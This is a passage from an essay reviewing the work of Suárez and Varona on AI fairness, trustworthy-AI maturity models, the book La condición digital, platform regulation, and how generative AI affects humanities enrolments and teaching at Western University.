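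The 2020 paper ends with the tentative suggestion that developers should either look for other methods or change how they use machine learning in systems for courts and similar institutions. In the thesis, Varona proposes treating fairness as a quality requirement, like security or response time, that a team plans for from the start. This is sensible, but the team would still have to test the finished program to see whether its precautions had worked. He also wants fairness judged person by person instead of by comparing groups. That is hard to reconcile with any kind of machine learning, since the program predicts what one person will do from data about others.

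### Published principles as a guide for designers

By 2020 governments, companies and the Vatican had issued principles for AI. In a chapter that the lab dates to 2021, Varona and Suárez asked whether a software designer could work from these principles. They took 35 documents that Jessica Fjeld and colleagues at Harvard had mapped and added six more to make 41. They read the documents closely, counted the most common words and phrases, and measured how varied and how similar the language was. Lizama-Mué and Suárez had used the same kind of analysis on Colombia's peace agreement. The chapter cites Suárez's 2018 essay to link the appearance of so many documents at once to competition between states over AI.

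The average document had 10,246 words, of which 359 stated and described the principles and only 136 gave guidance on carrying them out. The remaining 95 per cent or so was mostly background and arguments for having principles.

Varona and Suárez mainly distinguish between naming a value and telling an engineer what to do about it. A programmer can't build anything from a statement like "AI systems must be fair", which only names a value. Even in the guidance, about two-thirds of the verbs concerned understanding, analysing or evaluating, and only a third concerned applying or creating. "Privacy", "transparency" and "fairness" were among the most common words in the bare statements of the principles, but none of them ranked in the top ten once the descriptions were included.

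They conclude that language is the main obstacle to using the principles as a design method, and that policymakers and developers need a shared vocabulary. The verb count supports this better than the word count, because a short rule can be precise. They also report an average similarity of 81 per cent between documents, which they take as a sign of a common goal. But the measure compares how often words occur, and two documents can use the same words while disagreeing. They did not ask any developers to try the principles, which would have been a more direct test.

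### Separating bias from discrimination

The next paper, *Discrimination, Bias, Fairness, and Trustworthy AI* (Varona and Suárez, 2022), reviewed how governments, international bodies, companies, researchers and the Vatican defined these terms. Both men worked on the concept. Varona did the research and wrote the first draft, and Suárez edited and supervised.

They define bias as an action and discrimination as its outcome. Suppose a company with mostly male staff trains a recruitment program on its past hires. If the program marks down applicants because they are women, that is bias, and when a qualified woman loses the job as a result, that is discrimination. The company may then train its next program on records that include her rejection, so discrimination also causes bias.

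On this account, bias can come from the algorithm, from the way people collect and clean data, or from the habits of the development team. Varona and Suárez regroup IBM's list of human biases by the project stage at which a team might introduce each one. At the outset, for instance, a team may stick with a method because it has already invested in it. During testing, the team may look only for evidence that its system works.

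They found no agreed definition of fairness, and concluded that fairness depends on culture and that every new project needs its own assessment. For trustworthiness, they reduced a long list of desirable properties to four that a team can manage: transparency, security, project governance and bias management.

The distinction between action and outcome is useful in practice because a team can look for bias before it harms anyone. But the paper, which was meant to clarify the vocabulary, makes serious mistakes with other terms. It describes a robust system as one that is sensitive to changes in its input, which is nearly the opposite of the usual meaning. It also repeats, without objection, a definition of discrimination that consists of six kinds of bias.

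### A model for grading developers

Varona completed his thesis in February 2022 under Suárez and Pierre-Gerlier Forest of the University of Calgary. In it he turned the four features into a model for grading how ready a project team is to build trustworthy decision systems. He borrowed the structure from CMMI, an established scheme for grading companies' software development processes. Outside evaluators would interview the team, read its documents, offer training and issue a certificate.

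The model contains 74 recommended practices and two scales. The capability scale describes the extent to which a team manages a feature such as transparency. The maturity scale describes how consistently the team carries out the practices.

| Level | Capability | Maturity |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Unknown | Initial |
| 1 | Identified | Managed |
| 2 | Managed | Defined |
| 3 | Defined | Quantitatively managed |
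| 4 | – | Optimising |

The first practice under transparency is an early risk analysis of how a system could harm the people it affects. Varona applies it to software that American hospitals and insurers used to choose patients for extra care. Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues had shown in 2019 that the software disadvantaged Black patients even though race was not an input. It used medical costs as a sign of need, and Black patients had costs similar to those of healthier white patients.

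Before building anything, a team following the practice would write down that the same bill may mean different things for different patients. It would estimate how likely the problem was, plan a response and make someone responsible. Varona suggests preparing datasets that combine bills with medical conditions and length of stay, then changing one variable at a time and watching the program's accuracy. Under related practices, the team would also bring in nurses and billing experts and keep records. An evaluator who found evidence of such tasks would put the team at capability level 1. To reach level 2, the team would need a planned process with skilled staff, enough resources and regular review.

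The example also shows a weakness in the practice. The program was built to predict costs, so it may pass easily if the team measures accuracy by how well it predicts them. The fault shows up only when someone compares the program's choices with a separate measure of illness. Varona knows that illness is the right target, but the practice doesn't include a check for this, so a team could complete the paperwork and miss the problem.

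The scales also need work, because Varona numbers the maturity levels from zero in his definitions but from one in his worked examples. "Managed" is therefore level 1 in the definitions and level 2 in the examples, so two evaluators could give the same team different grades.

Varona did not test the model because, he explains, putting it into practice would have demanded too much. He instead describes how it might have worked in three known cases: the hospital software, Amazon's recruitment program and COMPAS, which American courts use to predict reoffending. Finding a practice that would have caught a failure is much easier once the failure is public. Early in the thesis, he accepts that no development process can ensure decisions free of discrimination. Later he writes that applying the model "guarantees" training data that represent what should be, but three hypothetical applications can't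 support that claim.

Suárez had a larger part in a related study of university teaching, as its principal investigator and first author. *The Ethical Skills We Are Not Teaching* (Suárez and Varona, 2022) evaluated courses on AI, ethics and society for SSHRC, the federal research council that had also funded the Hispanic Baroque project. According to SSHRC's summary of the same title, Canadian universities were not giving future AI workers the ethical skills they needed, and programmes in all 16 countries studied had the same gap. Varona expected this lack of training to make development teams resist his model.

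## La condición digital and the writing on generative AI

Suárez published *La condición digital* ("The Digital Condition") with the Madrid publisher Trotta in 2023, a few months after ChatGPT appeared. In it he argues that people now live so much of their lives through digital systems that these systems have changed what it means to be human. He blames a small number of companies for the form this change has taken. He has since turned to how generative AI affects teaching, writing and creativity.

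### From the human condition to the digital condition

In *La condición digital*, Suárez starts from the philosopher Hannah Arendt's *The Human Condition* (1958). According to Francisco Luna, a Spanish specialist in educational evaluation who reviewed the book for the journal *Participación Educativa*, Arendt defined the human condition by the capacities whose loss or transformation would deprive people of it. Suárez asks whether digital technology has already transformed those capacities, and answers in his first chapter that the human condition is now the digital condition.

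Suárez argues that almost everything people do with a digital device leaves data. Platforms collect the data, use it to predict people's behavior and then try to change that behavior, mainly to get them to buy more. People hand over the data because the services look free and the default settings are the easiest to accept. Each person becomes a *ser-datos*, or "data-being". Suárez thinks the project's last frontier is to replace a biological but free human condition with a programmable digital one.

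The book has ten chapters. In the first four, Suárez explains the aims of digitalisation, how it is run and the principles behind it. In the next four he describes digital profiles, which are types of person who already exist in digital society. One person can fit several profiles. Chapter 9 is about an ethics of digital limits, and in chapter 10 he defends a humanism that values people simply for being human. He also discusses uploading minds to the cloud, political polarisation and wearable devices that collect data from the body. Near the end he calls digitalisation the greatest migration in human history, and he closes by asking where we are going.

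Equating the human condition with the digital one goes too far, and Suárez himself provides some of the evidence against it. He treats the pandemic as a kind of training for digital life but also notes that much of what saved people came from essential workers in the analogue world. In 2024 he wrote more cautiously that the transformation "would be complete" once people experienced almost all the major elements of life digitally. It is easier to defend the weaker claim that companies can now watch and influence many activities that used to leave no record.

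### An ethics of digital limits

According to BookBeat's description of *La condición digital*, Suárez thinks platforms trap people in comfort by controlling friction, an idea he takes from military strategy. Friction here is whatever makes an action slower or harder. For example, a video site that plays the next video automatically removes the friction of choosing one.

Suárez responds with an ethics based on "human prejudice" and a set of everyday practices. The term "human prejudice" probably comes from the philosopher Bernard Williams, whose essay of that name defends a preference for human beings. In chapter 9, Suárez writes in the first person about limits he has set for himself and agreed on with his family and at work. Luna finds the chapter extraordinary and is convinced by it for that reason, though he doesn't say what the limits are. He calls the book excellent and raises no objections.

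One objection comes from an example in *Metaversos* (2025), a book that Suárez edited with Mauricio Vásquez Arias of Universidad EAFIT in Medellín, Colombia. For a show at the Sphere, an arena in Las Vegas, the ticket company accepted only tickets shown on a mobile phone and provided nobody to ask for an alternative. Suárez concludes that "digitality", his word for this way of organising life, is not negotiable. A person can leave their phone at home, but they will miss the concert. Personal limits work only where an alternative still exists, and often only a government can make companies provide one.

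### Platforms as infrastructure

Suárez made the case for regulation in a July 2023 interview with Javier López Rejas for the Spanish magazine *El Cultural*. He argued that platforms control the infrastructure of digital life and the digital economy. He asked why governments let companies do as they like with this infrastructure when they do not normally allow it in the analogue world. He also distinguished digital technology from the products companies sell and from the platforms that use those products to control a whole ecosystem. Governments can therefore regulate platforms and restrict products without giving up on the technology.

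This briefly answered a question he had mostly left open in his 2018 essay. His answer gives governments a reason to act but does not specify which rules to adopt. Regulating infrastructure can mean capping prices, requiring owners to serve everyone or taking the network into public ownership, and he did not choose among these options. In *Metaversos* he relies on the legal scholar Julie Cohen, who argues that platforms are more than infrastructure. She defines them as "strategies for introducing friction into networks", because they make people go through the owner's system to reach each other, which implies that rules about access matter most.

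Suárez went further when he later spoke to Jeff Renaud for Western University's magazine, suggesting that public institutions build their own AI infrastructure, with safeguards, as they do with schools and health care. He feared that relying only on private systems could undermine democracy. He also pointed out that Google has decades of search queries and transcripts of YouTube videos, which smaller companies can't match. He did not say what a public system would cost or how good it would need to be, which are the obvious difficulties.

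### Computers as tools

López Rejas also asked how people should relate to computers. Suárez answered that people should use, supervise and test them, as they have always done with tools. Although this answer treats computers like any other tool, he writes in *La condición digital*, according to Luna, that AI has put humanity into its greatest identity crisis ever.

The two statements are compatible if the first is advice and the second is a diagnosis. In his work on humanism, Suárez had also treated grammar and fiction as technologies that helped people adapt to a changing world. But the advice assumes that users know what the job is and can judge the result for themselves, and much of the book is about how platforms weaken that independence. Someone who has always written with ChatGPT may struggle to supervise its writing.

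AI agents make the formula harder to apply. An agent carries out a task, such as writing and correcting a program, in many steps with little human input. Checking every step takes away most of the benefit, but a user who checks only the result may miss what the agent did to get it. Testing an agent beforehand helps only if it behaves the same way in real work. Supervision and testing are still the right aims, but an ordinary user can't achieve them alone. "Use" is the weakest part of the formula because an agent makes choices that its user never sees.

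Suárez's vocabulary has moved in this direction. In 2024 he wanted students to learn to "manage, direct and govern" systems in which people and AI work together, which sounds more like running an office than using a tool.

### Humanities enrolments and ChatGPT

Suárez wrote *The Humanities in the 21st Century University* (2024) for Funcas, a Spanish economic research foundation. He argues that the humanities were in decline long before ChatGPT and should use generative AI to bring about changes they needed anyway.

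Ontario's universities had 51,907 humanities undergraduates in 2012–13 and 42,637 in 2020–21, a fall of nearly 18 per cent. Canadian enrolments fell by 28.6 per cent, but international students made up part of the loss. Over the same period, the number of undergraduates in all subjects rose by 15.4 per cent, from 355,969 to 410,829. (Suárez also gives a figure of 38.4 per cent, apparently by mistake.) The humanities' share fell from 14.6 to 10.4 per cent.

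Enrolment in Western's Faculty of Arts and Humanities fell from 1,149 students in 2013–14 to 870 in 2022–23, or 2.8 per cent of the university's students. The department figures add up to more than the faculty totals, presumably because some students take two subjects.

| Department | 2013–14 | 2022–23 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classical Studies | 126 | 78 | −38% |
| English and Writing | 582 | 420 | −28% |
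| French | 254 | 132 | −48% |
| Gender, Sexuality and Women's Studies | 110 | 113 | +3% |
| Languages and Cultures | 152 | 80 | −47% |
| Philosophy | 174 | 174 | 0% |
| Visual Arts | 257 | 189 | −26% |

Suárez belongs to Languages and Cultures, which lost almost half its students. Western's 2.8 per cent is not directly comparable with the provincial share, partly because the university puts History in its Faculty of Social Science. History also shrank, from 312 students to 171.

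The numbers matter because a faculty's budget at Western depends mainly on how many students it enrols, though it also earns money by teaching students from other faculties. Undergraduates must take one credit in arts and humanities and two in essay courses. A full-year essay course after first year includes at least 5,000 words of written work.

ChatGPT threatens this income because students can use it to write the essays, so the humanities' skill in teaching writing is less of an advantage. Western advised against using it at the time but let each lecturer decide whether to ban it. Suárez thinks the damage goes deeper, because the humanities have been based since the Renaissance on the belief that reading and writing form a person. He admits it is very hard to persuade students who have done little of either to write an essay, a story or even a marketing text without help.

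Suárez thinks generative AI most directly threatens two skills, producing content and writing. He extends the point to teaching, since lectures create content, exams and essays repeat it, and AI already does both convincingly. He calls lecturing to students who are shopping and chatting on their screens a "monumental waste of everyone's time". He thinks universities can still offer, besides a prestigious degree, the teacher's authority, research that feeds into teaching, and the experience of learning together in a particular place.

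Suárez relies on a 2023 LinkedIn report and an essay based on it to decide which skills will last. They suggest that generative AI can or will perform more than 500 skills, including some engineering, legal and financial skills that had seemed safe from automation. "People skills" such as communication, empathy, critical thinking and negotiation should hold their value for longer. These sources are a weak basis for redesigning a faculty. As Suárez mentions in a footnote, the report's method included asking ChatGPT questions, and LinkedIn belongs to Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor. A forecast from 2023 is also a poor guide to which skills will stay valuable over a forty-year career.

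### New degrees for the faculty

Suárez would first simplify the faculty's seven departments, cut the number of degrees and offer common courses on generative AI and ethics to the whole university. He would then add new degrees that combine several disciplines, keeping them only if enough students enrolled. He gives four examples:

- Immersive Experience Design would teach students to create experiences in physical spaces, with video and sound, or in virtual reality.
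- Design and Management of Future Systems would prepare them to run workplaces that people share with AI and robots. It would cover how AI works, ethics, negotiation and conflict resolution.
- People Skills, a provisional name, would develop leadership and negotiation earlier than most careers do.
- Anthropocene Studies would deal with human-induced changes to the planet, using methods from the study of complex systems.

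He would offer them as double degrees for the many students in science, business, health and management. They could also be separate professional programmes where demand was high enough. Lecturers would need retraining, and parts of the People Skills degree could become short courses for workers in industries such as construction.

Suárez gives better evidence for the problem than for his solution. He counts the students each department has lost but gives no figures for how many the new degrees might attract. He says only that courses in creativity draw "undeniable" numbers from every faculty and that similar programmes have done well at EAFIT. The first investment would go to Immersive Experience Design, a field in which his own lab already teaches.

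The article is in tension with *La condición digital*, in which he attacks the commercial forces that shape digital life. Here he wants the humanities to follow signals from the labour market. He asks whether Western has created a class of "luxury degrees", then recommends giving the new programmes the same "air of exclusivity". He also warns that a purely ideological response to the crisis would probably end as a critique of digital economies and societies, though his own book could fairly be described as one. He argues in his defence that the immediate threat is to jobs and departments, which is reasonable because a department has to stay open to teach students to be critical.

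### Selling experience at the Sphere

*Metaversos* has nine chapters on virtual and immersive worlds, several by members of the CulturePlex Lab. The book's subjects include museums, teaching and women's posts about virtual reality on Reddit. In the introduction, Vásquez Arias borrows the word "tectonics" from architecture to describe how designers construct immersive experiences. He traces these experiences back to a room in Pompeii, painted around 60 BC, that surrounded the viewer with images.

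Suárez's chapter describes what he calls the indexing of human experience. In the theory of signs, an index is a sign that points to something. A selfie points to a person, and a tag on a photograph might point to a concert. Platforms first collected these signs to target advertising, and with enough of them they could predict behaviour. Suárez argues that companies now use them to design and sell experiences, including physical ones. The psychologist Abraham Maslow put self-realisation at the top of human needs, above food and safety, but in this economy it becomes the base on which companies build everything else.

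The Sphere is his example. It opened in September 2023 with a concert by the rock band U2, cost $2.3 billion and has 160,000 loudspeakers. Suárez follows a customer, apparently himself, from the advertising campaign to the emails that arrive after the trip. One reminds the customer to complete a five-minute survey about the hotel. He estimates that the resort has 7,100 rooms, 70 per cent of them occupied, and that guests stay three nights:

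7,100 × 0.7 × 365 / 3 ≈ 604,700 stays a year

If every guest answered, they would do about three million minutes, or 50,000 hours, of unpaid work for the hotel. That equals about 25 full-time employees, which is not much for a resort of that size. His argument about data is stronger. A customer who deletes the ticket app after a visit has already handed over a record of it.

The chapter discusses AI only briefly. Suárez says that generative AI can interpret signs, as a person does, although it does not perceive anything through senses. This is hard to reconcile with the view that a computer is a tool like any other. He also cites a warning by Mustafa Suleyman, then head of the company Inflection AI, that generative AI could threaten the nation state within a decade. Suárez uses the warning to support his point that platforms are taking over the work of institutions, but he does not discuss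 how likely the threat is.

This is as close as he comes to catastrophic risk in the chapter, the Funcas article or the two magazine interviews. He doesn't discuss AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, in any of them. The "existential risk" he writes of in the Funcas article is the closure of humanities departments. He told López Rejas that the most urgent problems were those of the Anthropocene, the age in which human activity alters the planet. The CulturePlex Lab lists his 2024 paper on that subject, *Las instituciones del Antropoceno*, and a book on trust from the same year, *La confianza en el siglo XXI*.

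### Creativity as "the crafting of the self"

Renaud interviewed Suárez alongside Jeffrey Lupker, a music professor whose company, Staccato AI, makes AI tools for musicians. Suárez said that he defines creativity for his students as "the crafting of the self" and that he pays less attention to the product. He wants them to have a creative life whether they become footballers, musicians or managers. A machine can produce a song, but he thinks creativity also requires values, and that a person's attachment to those values matters as much as the process or the result.

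In the Funcas article he had explained why he thinks universities neglect this. Humanists learned by imitating the classics, and their devotion to great works led them to treat creativity as something for geniuses. At Western, only Studio Art and Writing focused wholly or partly on students' own creative skills. He proposed treating creativity as a set of practices that anyone can improve, with or without AI.

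This is attractive advice for teachers, and it gives students a reason to write badly for a while instead of asking ChatGPT to write well. But the argument that AI can't replace human creativity is nearly circular. If creativity means making oneself, nothing a machine makes could count as evidence against it, however good. In its studies of elBulli, the lab had judged creativity by the dishes, and a machine could compete by that standard. The definition also doesn't protect anyone's income. In the same feature, Lupker says session musicians will lose work if AI can do what songwriters used to hire them for.

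Suárez sees two paths for creative people, one through the body and its sensations and the other through the most advanced tools available, and he thinks they need both. He accepts that new technologies change how people think and feel even when they resist, and says the best response, even in the worst case, is to give people the skills to survive in the new ecosystem. He adds that many parts of the world still lack reliable electricity, so without a deliberate effort the benefits of AI will stay limited to a few people.
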